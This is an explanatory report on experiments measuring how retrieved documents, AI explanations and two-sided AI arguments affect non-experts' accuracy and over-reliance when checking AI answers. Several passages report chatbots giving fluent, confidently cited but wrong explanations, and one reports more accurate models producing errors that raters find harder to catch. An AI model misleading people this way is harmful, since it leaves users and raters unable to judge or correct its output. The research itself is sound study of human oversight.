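# How retrieved evidence affects non-experts' judgements of whether AI output is accurate

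## What it means to check an AI answer against retrieved documents

Retrieved evidence is text that a search system selects from existing documents as relevant to a statement. A person can read it before deciding whether the statement is true. Search engines have long supplied such text, and chatbots now attach it to their own answers. Researchers mostly study its effect on non-experts, people with no training in fact-checking or in the subject at hand. They are usually paid online participants. Some stand in for ordinary readers, and others are raters, whom AI developers pay to judge model outputs for training or evaluation.

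An experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) included the claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Most people could only guess from memory whether this is true. NASA's *Neptune Moons Facts* lists 16 known moons, and Voyager 2, which flew past in 1989, is the only spacecraft to have visited so far, so the claim is true.

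A reader checking an AI answer can get documents in several ways, which require very different amounts of work. An experimenter or a fact-checking tool can place passages beside the claim, so the reader only has to read them. A chatbot can attach citations to its own answer, which leaves the reader to open each link and find the relevant lines. Or the reader can use a search engine, which also requires wording the query and deciding which results to trust.

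### How a system finds passages and writes from them

Older search methods match words. BM25, the standard formula of this kind, gives a passage points for every query word it contains. Rare words add more points than common ones, so "Neptune" counts for far more than "only". Each repeat of a word adds fewer points than the last, and long passages lose points because they contain more words of every sort. The system returns the passages with the highest totals. Because the matching is literal, a paragraph about Neptune's "satellites" gets no points for the query word "moons".

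Newer systems match by meaning. A neural network converts each passage into a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. The network is trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. The system converts the claim in the same way and returns the nearest passages. Si and colleagues used such a system to fetch ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, averaging 188 words each, which gave the reader nearly 1,900 words to read.

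A passage can be close in meaning to a claim but lack the evidence needed to check it. The extract that Si and colleagues print for the Neptune claim describes Voyager 2's approach to the moons Nereid and Triton and its discovery of a tilted magnetic field. It does not give the number of moons or rule out a second spacecraft. Researchers measure this problem with retrieval recall, which is how often the retrieved passages contain the sentences a person needs to decide whether the claim is true. In this experiment, the ten paragraphs contained all the necessary sentences for 81.5% of the claims and at least one necessary sentence for 93.0%. For nearly one claim in five, then, even a person who read all ten paragraphs would have lacked some of the evidence.

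When a chatbot answers from retrieved text, software combines the passages, the user's question and an instruction into one prompt, and the language model generates a reply by continuing that prompt word by word. Si and colleagues put the ten Wikipedia paragraphs first, then the claim, then a request to judge the claim from that evidence and briefly explain the judgement. The model, an early version of OpenAI's ChatGPT, judged 78.0% of the claims correctly with the passages and 59.5% without them. But because the model writes new sentences, its reply can add information that is not in the passages or misstate what they say. In one condition the researchers also had ChatGPT insert the citation markers itself, and a marker generated this way can point to a passage that does not support the sentence before it.

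The Wikipedia paragraph is evidence. ChatGPT's judgement that the claim is true is a verdict, and the text it generates to support that verdict is an explanation, even where it quotes Wikipedia. The distinction matters because an explanation can sound well sourced and still mislead. When Si and colleagues asked ChatGPT to argue that the Neptune claim was false, it produced a fluent paragraph for that side too.

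### A faithful citation and a true answer

Real evidence can be wrong too. *Neptune's Moons*, a page on the educational website Enchanted Learning, gives the number of moons as 13. A chatbot that answered "13" and linked to this page would have represented its source accurately but given a false answer. A conscientious reader who opened the link would find the matching sentence and become more confident in the error. A verdict can also be right when the explanation for it contains an error. ChatGPT's explanation for the Neptune claim put the number at 14, which is out of date by NASA's present count, but its verdict was correct.

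Checking an answer against a document involves asking whether the document contains the statement and whether the document is correct. Anyone who reads carefully can answer the first question, but the second takes some knowledge of the source, its age or rival sources, which non-experts tend to lack. Many experiments barely test the second question. Si and colleagues used claims from FoolMeTwice, a collection in which paid writers composed deceptive claims from Wikipedia pages, with Wikipedia sentences as the proof. Participants could therefore judge a claim correctly by finding the right sentence in the passages, without considering whether Wikipedia was correct.

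### How researchers score reliance

Ground truth is the label that researchers treat as correct, and accuracy is the share of a person's judgements that match it. The acceptance rate is the share of cases in which the person's final answer agrees with the AI's, right or wrong. Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. *From Text to Trust* (2025), a study of AI-assisted predictions about income and reoffending, measures over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that they rejected. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that both can occur because people often cannot tell whether a given recommendation is correct.

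A single accuracy figure blends the cases in which the AI is right with those in which it is wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then

total accuracy = p × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

For true-or-false claims, a person's accuracy can be calculated exactly from their reliance on the AI. They are correct only if they accept the AI's verdict when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accuracy therefore equals 1 minus the under-reliance score on claims the AI gets right, and 1 minus the over-reliance score on claims it gets wrong.

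The total can leave out a lot. In an invented example, two groups each judge 100 AI verdicts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Trusting group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts accepted (of 80) | 76 (95%) | 68 (85%) |
| Wrong verdicts rejected (of 20) | 4 (20%) | 12 (60%) |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 76% |
| Total accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Both groups score 80%, as would somebody who accepted every verdict unread. The sceptical group caught three times as many errors as the trusting group, but also rejected eight more correct verdicts. The better habit depends on p, the share of AI verdicts that are right. If the AI were right only half the time, the trusting group would score 57.5% and the sceptical group 72.5%. If it were right 95% of the time, the trusting group would lead by about 91% to 84%. An experiment that includes many wrong AI answers therefore favours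 sceptical participants.

The acceptance rate is also a poor summary. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy as one of several signs of excessive reliance. By that rule, only the trusting group relies too much, yet the sceptical group still accepted eight wrong verdicts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how widely people's accuracy can vary at the same acceptance rate. If an AI is right in 66.7% of cases and people accept 66.7% of its answers, they score 100% when they reject only wrong answers and 33.3% when they reject only right ones.

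A person who accepts a wrong AI answer may already have believed it, in which case the AI changed nothing. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only where the person's first answer was right, the AI's advice was wrong, and the person switched. If the first answer matches the advice, researchers cannot infer reliance. This method requires people to answer before they see the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that had objective measures of reliance, and 20 of them used this step-by-step procedure. If an experiment collects no first answer, researchers can compare its participants with a separate group that judges the same claims without help, but only on average, not for any one person.

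Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found that the usual definitions can classify the same results as both under-reliance and over-reliance. People with AI help often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which looks like under-reliance because they should have followed the AI more. Yet most of the loss in such experiments comes from people accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the AI when its answer differs from their own. They separately consider how well the person chooses when to follow it. Someone can follow the AI exactly as often as an ideal decision-maker would but in the wrong cases, and Guo and colleagues call the resulting drop in performance "discrimination loss".

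Evidence ought to reduce that loss. A warning label could make people reject more AI answers, whether right or wrong, which would lower over-reliance but raise under-reliance. Documents are worth the reading time only if they help people tell wrong answers from right ones.

### What people do with a bare AI answer

Any benefit from evidence has to be measured against people who get no help and people who see an AI answer without documents. Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested the second group, both using chatbots designed to give wrong answers.

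Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball. The tempting answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. In the first study, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and another 238 could consult a chatbot at any time. Hidden instructions made the chatbot return, at random, either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale.

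People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and faulty advice 79.8% of the time. The second figure is widely cited, but it overstates the chatbot's influence because the faulty advice matched a mistake that many people make unaided. Accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Faulty advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. With the chatbot right about half the time, overall accuracy comes to about 51%, so a report that gave only the overall figure would have shown a modest benefit from the chatbot. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who had received more faulty answers were not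 significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave then tested whether motivation would help. In their third study, with 450 online participants, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and were told after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and their accuracy on puzzles with faulty advice was 45.5%, compared with 30.7%. The same treatment raised accuracy without the chatbot from 42.4% to 64.2%, so people given faulty advice still did much worse than people working alone.

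Participants in those studies had no formal option to abstain. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) made abstaining its main measure. Across five experiments, 3,132 people received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose these questions because the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. They reasoned that deferring to a reliable adviser is sensible, so only an unreliable one can reveal misplaced deference. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the model declined 6%. In a repeat that used stored AI answers, the rates were 44% and 3%.

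Without money at stake, people who worked alone answered 27.5% of the questions correctly, and people with AI access answered 9.2% correctly. Some people must have given up correct answers for the model's wrong ones. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Winning or losing ten cents per question made people ask for advice less often and answer somewhat more accurately. But even in the experiment where people were reminded of the stake before each question, those with AI access declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for those without. People also rarely declined when the advice appeared automatically. With no money at stake, they declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% in the group without AI.

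These numbers cover only one case of the formula, people's accuracy when the AI is wrong, with p close to zero. They don't measure how a chatbot affects accuracy in ordinary use, and Marcoccia and colleagues report that several stronger models often got all but the hardest question right. IBM Think, an IBM news page that interviewed Capraro, noted that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed and that the experiments did not test whether source links would reduce misplaced confidence. Links might not have helped much with these questions, because the researchers picked details so minor that online text hardly mentions them, and a search could easily have found nothing to check the model's answer against.

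## Wikipedia passages compared with ChatGPT explanations

People answering the film questions had nothing to check the chatbot against, whereas people in the experiment with the Neptune claim had Wikipedia. Si and colleagues first reported the results of that experiment in 2023 and published them in June 2024 in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference. It was the first direct comparison of retrieved passages with a chatbot's explanations for helping people judge difficult claims. The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI replaced long ago, so its error rate doesn't show how accurate current systems are. The findings on what people did when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong may stay relevant for longer.

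Si and colleagues recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants, and divided them into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims true or false, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and wrote down how they had decided. That makes 1,600 judgements, although the paper gives the total as 1,500. The claims came from a pool of 200, half of them true, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia. One group saw only the claims. The passage group also got ten Wikipedia paragraphs per claim, but had to click to open all except the first. The explanation group got ChatGPT's explanation, including its verdict, but no passages. The remaining two groups tested possible remedies for over-reliance. One read ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, and the other got both the passages and the explanation.

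ChatGPT wrote its explanations from those same paragraphs, so the experiment compared nearly 1,900 words of raw text with a short paragraph based on it, which included a verdict that was right 78% of the time. The instructions discouraged all participants from looking things up online.

*Fool Me Twice* (Eisenschlos, Dhingra and colleagues, 2021) describes the game that produced the claims, which was designed to make them hard. Google employees each took a random Wikipedia page, wrote a true or false statement about it and marked the sentences that proved or refuted it. Other players then saw two claims and had to pick the false one against the clock, and they gave up points if they used clues. A writer earned points only if the other player got the answer right but needed time or clues, which rewarded claims that were difficult but fair. Writers could also see which sentences a simple search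 system would fetch for their claim and which words had led it there, so they could avoid those words. For example, one claim was that the judge Charles Evans Hughes "shuffled off this mortal coil in Massachusetts", while the Wikipedia text was that he died in a cottage in Osterville. Even with clues, players picked the wrong claim 20.4% of the time.

### Similar accuracy at different speeds

People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Passages raised accuracy to 73% and explanations to 74%. Both gains were statistically significant, but the one-point difference between them was not. If the spreads Si and colleagues report are standard deviations across participants, which fits their test statistics, the true difference could be anywhere from about seven points in favour of passages to about nine in favour of explanations.

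The difference in speed was much clearer. Passage readers took 2.53 minutes per claim and explanation readers took 1.01. Passage readers cannot have read all ten paragraphs in that time, because they would have needed to read about 740 words a minute, roughly three times as fast as most adults. Many probably skimmed for the highlighted words from the claim or left some paragraphs closed. The 73% therefore measures how accurate people were with the passages available, and reading all ten carefully might have produced a higher figure.

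Neither group was as accurate as ChatGPT. Someone who accepted every ChatGPT verdict would have scored 78%, four points more than the group that read its explanations.

### When ChatGPT was right and when it was wrong

Si and colleagues then separated the claims that ChatGPT had judged correctly from those it had judged wrongly. They did this for all five groups, including people who never saw a ChatGPT verdict.

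| What people saw | Accuracy where ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

The claims that ChatGPT got wrong were also harder for people. On these claims, people working unaided were 12 points less accurate and those who read Wikipedia passages were 25 points less accurate, although neither group had seen anything ChatGPT wrote.

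Participants who read ChatGPT's explanations accepted 65% of its wrong verdicts. On the same claims, 51% of unaided answers were wrong, so the explanations increased errors by about 14 percentage points compared with no help, and by 19 points compared with Wikipedia passages. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that most wrong explanations did not make them suspicious. In their written reasons, people often said that the explanation looked convincing, particularly when it quoted the passages, though some of those quotations were wrong. Others wrote that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject.

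People who rejected a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself (40.7% of reasons). For example, ChatGPT labelled the Hughes claim, which is true, as "false", but its explanation then placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial in New York. One participant wrote that it "sounds like it's actually agreeing with the claim". Readers can spot a contradiction without documents or knowledge of the subject, but this check would miss a wrong explanation whose false details were consistent.

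People gave different reasons for the opposite mistake, rejecting a correct explanation. Of these reasons, 46.4% were based on their own knowledge or a guess. One participant accepted a false claim about a music room for well-behaved inmates at Alcatraz because they seemed to remember it from a tour of the prison. Another 25.0% of the reasons were about wrong or poor reasoning in the explanation.

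### Arguments for both sides

People may believe a single explanation whether it is right or wrong, but also showing them the opposing argument might make them think. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT write one paragraph on why each claim was true and another on why it was false, and showed the two side by side with no overall verdict. Compared with showing a single explanation, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where that explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% where it was right. Both changes were statistically significant.

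People most often compared how strong the two arguments seemed (41.8% of reasons). This comparison works if the false argument is visibly weaker, as it was for a true claim about Neptune. ChatGPT's argument against the claim treated proposals for future missions as proof that more than one spacecraft had visited, and 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". In 26.9% of reasons, people noted that both paragraphs led to the same answer. For example, when ChatGPT had to defend the false claim that the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane* had sold for more than $100,000, participants saw that both paragraphs indicated there was more than one sled.

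The method fails when the paragraph arguing for the wrong answer contains an invented fact. One claim was that Joe Torre led the New York Yankees baseball team to four championships and ranks third in major-league history with 2,326 wins as a manager, but he ranks fifth. ChatGPT's supporting paragraph ranked him third and its refuting paragraph ranked him fifth, both citing Wikipedia. A reader who doesn't follow baseball can't tell from the paragraphs alone which rank is correct, and some participants chose wrongly. One sentence from a page listing managers by wins would have given them the correct rank.

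Compared with a single explanation, the two-sided version raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on the claims ChatGPT got wrong and lowered it by 14 points on those it got right. It would therefore raise total accuracy only if ChatGPT were right less than 60% of the time (0.21 / 0.35). ChatGPT was right 78% of the time, and the figures in the table give a total of about 69%, which is lower than for passages or single explanations. The two-sided version also did not clearly beat passages on the difficult claims, at 56% against 54%.

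A longer exchange might help more, because each side could point out the other's errors. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o debate claims about COVID-19 for three rounds. The human judge in each debate could question either copy. The 68 judges included equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views of the disease. They read the arguments, which drew on and cited sources, but not the source passages. Across 448 sessions, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. In another 448 sessions, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side, and accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

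The ten-point advantage for debate depends heavily on how often the single adviser was right. Rahman and colleagues assigned its side at random, so it defended the false answer in about half the sessions. By their session counts, judges were right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the true answer and 37% when it argued for the false one, close to the 87% and 35% for ChatGPT's explanations. At 84% and 37%, judges would have done as well with a single adviser as with debate if the adviser had been right about 70% of the time. This estimate is rough, because a model told to defend a false answer may write differently from one that gives a wrong answer by mistake. Still, arguments for both sides look most useful where a single answer would often be wrong.

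### Passages and an explanation together

The other remedy was to show the passages together with an explanation that cited them, so that people could check one against the other. When ChatGPT was right, people were as accurate as with the explanation alone (87%). When it was wrong, their accuracy was 43%, compared with 35% for people who saw only the explanation and 54% for those who saw only the passages. The paper's introduction describes this as a significant reduction in over-reliance, but the reported test does not support that, because a rise from 35% to 43% could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

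People who had both the passages and an explanation took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than people who had only the passages, so most apparently did look at the passages. Most also wrote that they had based their judgement on the passages because ChatGPT might not be credible. When they correctly rejected a wrong explanation, 63.5% of their reasons cited information in the passages and only 15.9% cited a contradiction in the explanation. They still did 11 points worse than people who had only the passages, although this difference is not statistically significant either. Some may have read the passages with ChatGPT's conclusion already in mind.

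Si and colleagues conclude that combining passages with explanations may be redundant, though their data are also consistent with a small benefit. Weighting the two columns by how often ChatGPT was right gives about 77% for the combination, roughly 74% for passages alone and 76% for explanations alone. Sixteen people per group are too few to tell whether such differences are real. Google DeepMind later tested similar combinations with raters.

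When people who saw both the Wikipedia passages and ChatGPT's explanation rejected a correct explanation, they had usually misread the evidence (38.1% of the reasons) or lacked enough of it (28.6%). One false claim was that the Bee Gees went on tour eleven times. ChatGPT's explanation listed nine tours and correctly did not accept the claim. One participant found mostly songs and a couple of tours in the passages, and nothing about eleven tours, but marked the claim true. The task had no "not enough information" option, so the participant had to choose true or false without enough evidence.

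### When the search missed something

For 37 of the 200 claims, the ten retrieved paragraphs lacked at least one necessary sentence. Every group that received help did worse on those claims, and the drop was especially large in the two groups that read passages. The unaided group showed no such drop, which makes it less likely that the other groups did worse simply because those claims were harder for people.

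Missing evidence also made ChatGPT less accurate. It was right on 131 of the 163 claims with complete evidence (80.4%) and 25 of the other 37 (67.6%). If the search had been perfect and ChatGPT had kept its 80.4% accuracy, its overall score would have risen by less than two and a half points. Of its 44 wrong verdicts, 32 came when its prompt contained all the necessary sentences, so most of its errors were in reading or reasoning. A person with the same passages could in principle have caught these errors, but would first have had to find the right sentences among ten paragraphs.

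Si and colleagues compared cases where the search system succeeded with cases where it failed, and did not remove evidence on purpose. In later experiments, researchers have controlled whether background was missing.

### Confidence in wrong judgements

Si and colleagues converted the five confidence ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. People who saw only the claim had appropriately low confidence, since they were mostly guessing. With any kind of help, average confidence was above 0.6 for both correct and wrong judgements, so people could not have used their confidence to decide which claims to recheck.

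The two groups given passages were more confident than the two groups that read only ChatGPT's text, whether their answers were right or wrong. Perhaps the effort of searching through text makes people feel they have checked the answer, but the experiment did not test why the passages raised confidence.

Xu, Han and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment* that wrong labels from a language model also misled paid participants, but that these participants reported lower confidence when they erred by relying on the model. This doubt was not enough to prevent the errors, but it could be useful if an interface prompted people to act on it.

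### How accurate an explanation has to be

Total accuracy was nearly the same for passages and explanations because the gains and losses happened to balance at ChatGPT's error rate. The formula from the previous section shows what would happen at other rates. If p is again the share of verdicts that are right, then

accuracy with passages = 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

accuracy with explanations = 0.87p + 0.35(1 − p).

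Compared with passages, explanations raise accuracy by 0.08 where the verdict is right and lower it by 0.19 where it is wrong. If p is the share of verdicts that are right, these effects cancel out when 0.08p = 0.19(1 − p), which gives p = 0.19 / 0.27, or about 70%. Explanations therefore produce more correct judgements than passages only when more than about 70% of verdicts are right. GPT-3.5's share was 78%, only just above that.

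If a newer model were right 95% of the time and people responded as they did in 2023, explanation readers would judge 84.4% of claims correctly and passage readers 77.8%. Among 1,000 claims, the model would get 50 wrong, and explanation readers would misjudge about 33 of those and passage readers about 23. On the other 950, explanation readers would reject about 124 correct verdicts, while passage readers would misjudge about 200 claims. Explanations would therefore prevent about 76 mistakes on claims the model got right but lead readers to accept nearly ten more of its errors, a net gain of about 67 correct judgements. Passages would be the better choice only if accepting an AI error did at least about eight times as much harm as rejecting a correct answer. That is plausible for a question about drug doses but less so for one about a band such as the Bee Gees.

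Total accuracy is an odd goal when the model is this accurate, because accepting every verdict unread would score 95%, far more than either group scored. People check such a model to catch its remaining errors, and they did this better with passages.

All of this assumes that people's accuracy stays at 87% with right explanations and 35% with wrong ones as models improve, but both figures could change. In 2023, people often caught wrong explanations because ChatGPT contradicted itself. If newer models rarely do that, and everyone who relied on such contradictions were fooled instead, accuracy with wrong explanations would fall to about 21%, and the break-even point would rise to about 80%. But clearer reasoning might raise the 87% by persuading some of the people who rejected right explanations because they were badly argued.

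Some direct evidence suggests that better models' errors are harder to spot. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's reasoning helps a rater decide whether its answer is right. Their score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so a rater can't do well just by trusting an accurate model. Across seven models and five sets of mathematical and factual questions, the most accurate models tended to have the lowest scores, mainly because raters did worse on their wrong answers. Training had a similar effect within one small open model, Tulu 3.1. On school arithmetic problems, raters who saw the reasoning recognised 71.7% of the wrong answers they had misjudged without it. After a further stage of training on preferences between answers, they recognised 60.2%.

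Those raters were AI models, so the result may not hold for people. Zhu and colleagues compared them with 19 undergraduates on 40 competition mathematics problems and found moderate agreement. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the model's reasoning and 80.9% with it. For factual questions, rewriting the reasoning in simpler or more orderly language brought no consistent improvement. Adding the results of a separate fact-check brought a consistent improvement of between 0.03 and 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike the rewriting, the fact-check gave raters outside information to check with.

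People may also check less when errors become rare. Psychologists have long reported this among operators of automated machinery, as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects with no visible sign of failure. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples were very small and the task was not fact-checking. Still, GPT-3.5 was wrong on more than one claim in five, and a reader who meets one error in twenty might be less watchful than the 2023 participants were.

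### What the study could not settle

The break-even point of 70% is very uncertain. Each participant saw only four or five wrong explanations on average, so each group produced about 70 judgements on them, and individuals differed widely. If the advantage of 0.08 and the disadvantage of 0.19 each shift by one standard error, in opposite directions, the break-even point can fall to about 45% or rise to about 90%. The study is good evidence that wrong explanations mislead people more than passages do, but it cannot establish how accurate explanations must be to become the better choice.

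A few of the explanations counted as wrong may have been right. When Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that both people and computer models had misjudged, they found that two had the wrong label and two more lacked a necessary piece of evidence. They also found claims on which Wikipedia contradicted itself, such as whether the end of the film *Inception* is a dream. Such cases are probably rare overall, but they are likely to be more common among claims where a model disagrees with the label, which are the claims Si and colleagues used to measure over-reliance.

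The largest gap is that Si and colleagues sorted their results by whether ChatGPT's verdict was correct, but never by whether the passages were. Wikipedia supplied both the passages and the official answers. On claims that ChatGPT judged wrongly, people who read its explanations scored 35%, but they were reading text that argued for a false conclusion. People who read the passages scored 54% on such claims, with text that was usually accurate, though sometimes incomplete. People may well trust a false passage as readily as a false explanation, but almost nobody in this experiment was shown a false passage.

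## Checking extracted facts with a full article, three passages or an AI explanation

Si and colleagues gave people paragraphs from Wikipedia but never the full pages, so they couldn't measure what readers lose when a search system picks out a few paragraphs. In March 2026, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, published an experiment that compared full articles with selected passages. It also used a different task, in which people judged whether an AI system had correctly copied facts from an article into a table. Biomedical researchers and lawyers use AI for this kind of work, called data extraction, and someone then has to check the table. As in the Wikipedia experiment, people only had to check statements against a source, not judge whether the source was right.

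The CSIRO team recruited 162 adults in the United States through Prolific and put 54 in each of three groups. Each person checked 15 answers, five from each of three popular-science articles about animals. The five answers covered the same fields for every article: the location of the study, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. Participants marked each answer right or wrong and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A button beside the answer opened the supporting information. One group got the whole article as a searchable PDF, the second got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third got an explanation by a language model. Neither the second nor the third group could see the full article.

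Participants believed they were checking an AI system's work, but the researchers had deliberately made 70% of the answers correct and the rest wrong. The researchers therefore knew where every error was. However, planted errors may not resemble the ones an AI system makes by itself, and some may be easier to spot.

### When the search query contains a wrong answer

The researchers used BM25, a word-matching formula, to choose the paragraphs, and they included the answer that the participant had to check in the query. This works well for correct answers because they tend to share words with the sentence that proves them. When the answer is wrong, the search includes the wrong answer's words, so the paragraphs it returns depend on the kind of mistake.

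One of the articles, for example, *A surprisingly effective way to save the capercaillie* (Sutherland, Bamber and Lambin, 2025), describes how researchers left deer carcasses in a Scottish national park so that pine martens would eat fewer eggs of the capercaillie, a rare grouse. They counted the chicks with camera traps. If the table gives "camera traps" as the digital technology, the search will find the two paragraphs that mention them, and the reader can confirm the answer at once.

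Suppose the table said "GPS collars" instead (this wrong answer and the next two are invented). The article doesn't contain "GPS", "collars", "digital" or "technology", so the search has almost nothing to match. It may return three paragraphs that don't mention equipment, and the reader can't learn the true answer from those. A wrong answer that changes one detail is easier to catch. "Feeding predators reduced the number of chicks per hen" shares most of its words with the paragraph that reports a 130% increase, so the search would probably return that paragraph, which refutes the claim.

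The riskiest mistakes are those containing words from elsewhere in the article. If the table listed "killing pine martens" as a recommended action, the search would favour a paragraph that opens with those words and concedes that killing them "might offer short-term relief". The article goes on to argue against killing them, but a hasty reader could take the paragraph as support for the table's entry.

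With the GPS collars, a reader can still reach the right judgement by rejecting any answer that the passages don't mention. This works because the query included the answer, so BM25 would very likely have found any mention of GPS collars in the article. But the rule fails when a correct answer is worded differently from the article. "Global warming" is a fair description of one threat to the capercaillie, but Sutherland and colleagues write "climate change", which BM25 would not match.

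### Faster checking, similar accuracy

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Among correct judgements, passages cut the time per answer by 28% and explanations cut it by 45%. All the differences in time were statistically significant. The groups' accuracy did not differ significantly, although the result was fairly close to the usual threshold (p = 0.08).

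The capercaillie article is under 1,000 words long. Five judgements at 45.8 seconds each come to a little under four minutes, about as long as it takes to read such an article once. A search system could therefore save little reading time, but passages should save more on longer documents. Butcher, Zilka and colleagues (2023), in *Optimising Human-Machine Collaboration for Efficient High-Precision Information Extraction from Text Documents*, tested this on judges' sentencing remarks in murder cases, which ranged from 500 to 14,000 words. Their software suggested facts about each case, each with a short extract. Checking one suggestion per search method took an average of 102 seconds per case, regardless of document length, while reading by hand took longer for longer documents. Above about 4,000 words, using the software was roughly ten times faster than reading by hand.

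Checking suggested extracts saved time but missed facts. With one suggestion per search method, Butcher and colleagues recovered 56% of the facts in the documents. With up to three, they recovered 78%, but the time rose to 227 seconds. The checker seldom approved anything false, making five mistakes in 260 judgements. These mistakes came from extracts that left out context. In one extract, a judge declined to find "a lack of premeditation", meaning a lack large enough to reduce the sentence, and the checker marked the murder as not premeditated. In the full text, the judge had also declined to find enough planning to increase the sentence, so the text did not clearly support either label. The checker was one of the paper's authors and had already extracted facts from such documents by hand, so a newcomer would probably make more mistakes.

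Long documents do not always slow people down this much. In *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a test built from inconsistencies in research papers, people with academic backgrounds took a median of 145 seconds with the exact excerpts and 169 seconds with the whole paper. The excerpts always came first, so practice may have narrowed the gap.

All three CSIRO groups beat the 70% they would have scored by marking every answer correct, whereas no group in the Wikipedia experiment beat ChatGPT's own score. The CSIRO task was easier in one respect, because each answer concerned a single short article rather than a chain of facts from an encyclopedia.

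### How many wrong answers each group caught

An ideal checker would have accepted 70% of the answers. The explanation group accepted significantly more, and the passage group accepted significantly fewer. The article group accepted 71.5%.

Acceptance and accuracy together are enough to estimate how many errors each group caught. Let a be the share of right answers that a group accepted and r the share of wrong answers that it rejected. Then

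accuracy = 0.7a + 0.3r

acceptance = 0.7a + 0.3(1 − r).

Subtracting the second line from the first removes a and leaves

accuracy − acceptance = 0.6r − 0.3

r = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6.

For the article group, r = (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 74%. Adding the two equations instead gives a = (accuracy + acceptance − 0.3) / 1.4, or about 91% for the same group.

| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Errors missed per 1,000 answers | Right answers rejected per 1,000 answers |
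|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 74% | 91% | 79 | 64 |
| Three passages | 81% | 84% | 58 | 111 |
| AI explanation | 40% | 98% | 178 | 14 |

People with AI explanations missed about three times as many errors as people with passages. Their overall accuracy was barely lower, because 70% of the answers were correct and they almost never rejected a correct one. They were just as confident as the other groups.

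These figures are approximate because 70% of 15 is 10.5, so no one can have seen exactly that share of correct answers, and because the researchers left out some responses. If each person saw four wrong answers out of 15, the groups caught 77%, 85% and 39% of them. If each saw five, the groups caught 71%, 78% and 41%, but the explanation group would then have accepted slightly more than 100% of the right answers, which is impossible. The order of the groups is the same either way.

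The researchers' own analysis of the wrong answers is consistent with the estimates. The explanation group did significantly worse on those answers, by about 1.2 standard deviations compared with the article group and 1.8 compared with the passage group. The passage group's seven-point lead over the article group is much less certain. Judging by the spread implied by the reported tests, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

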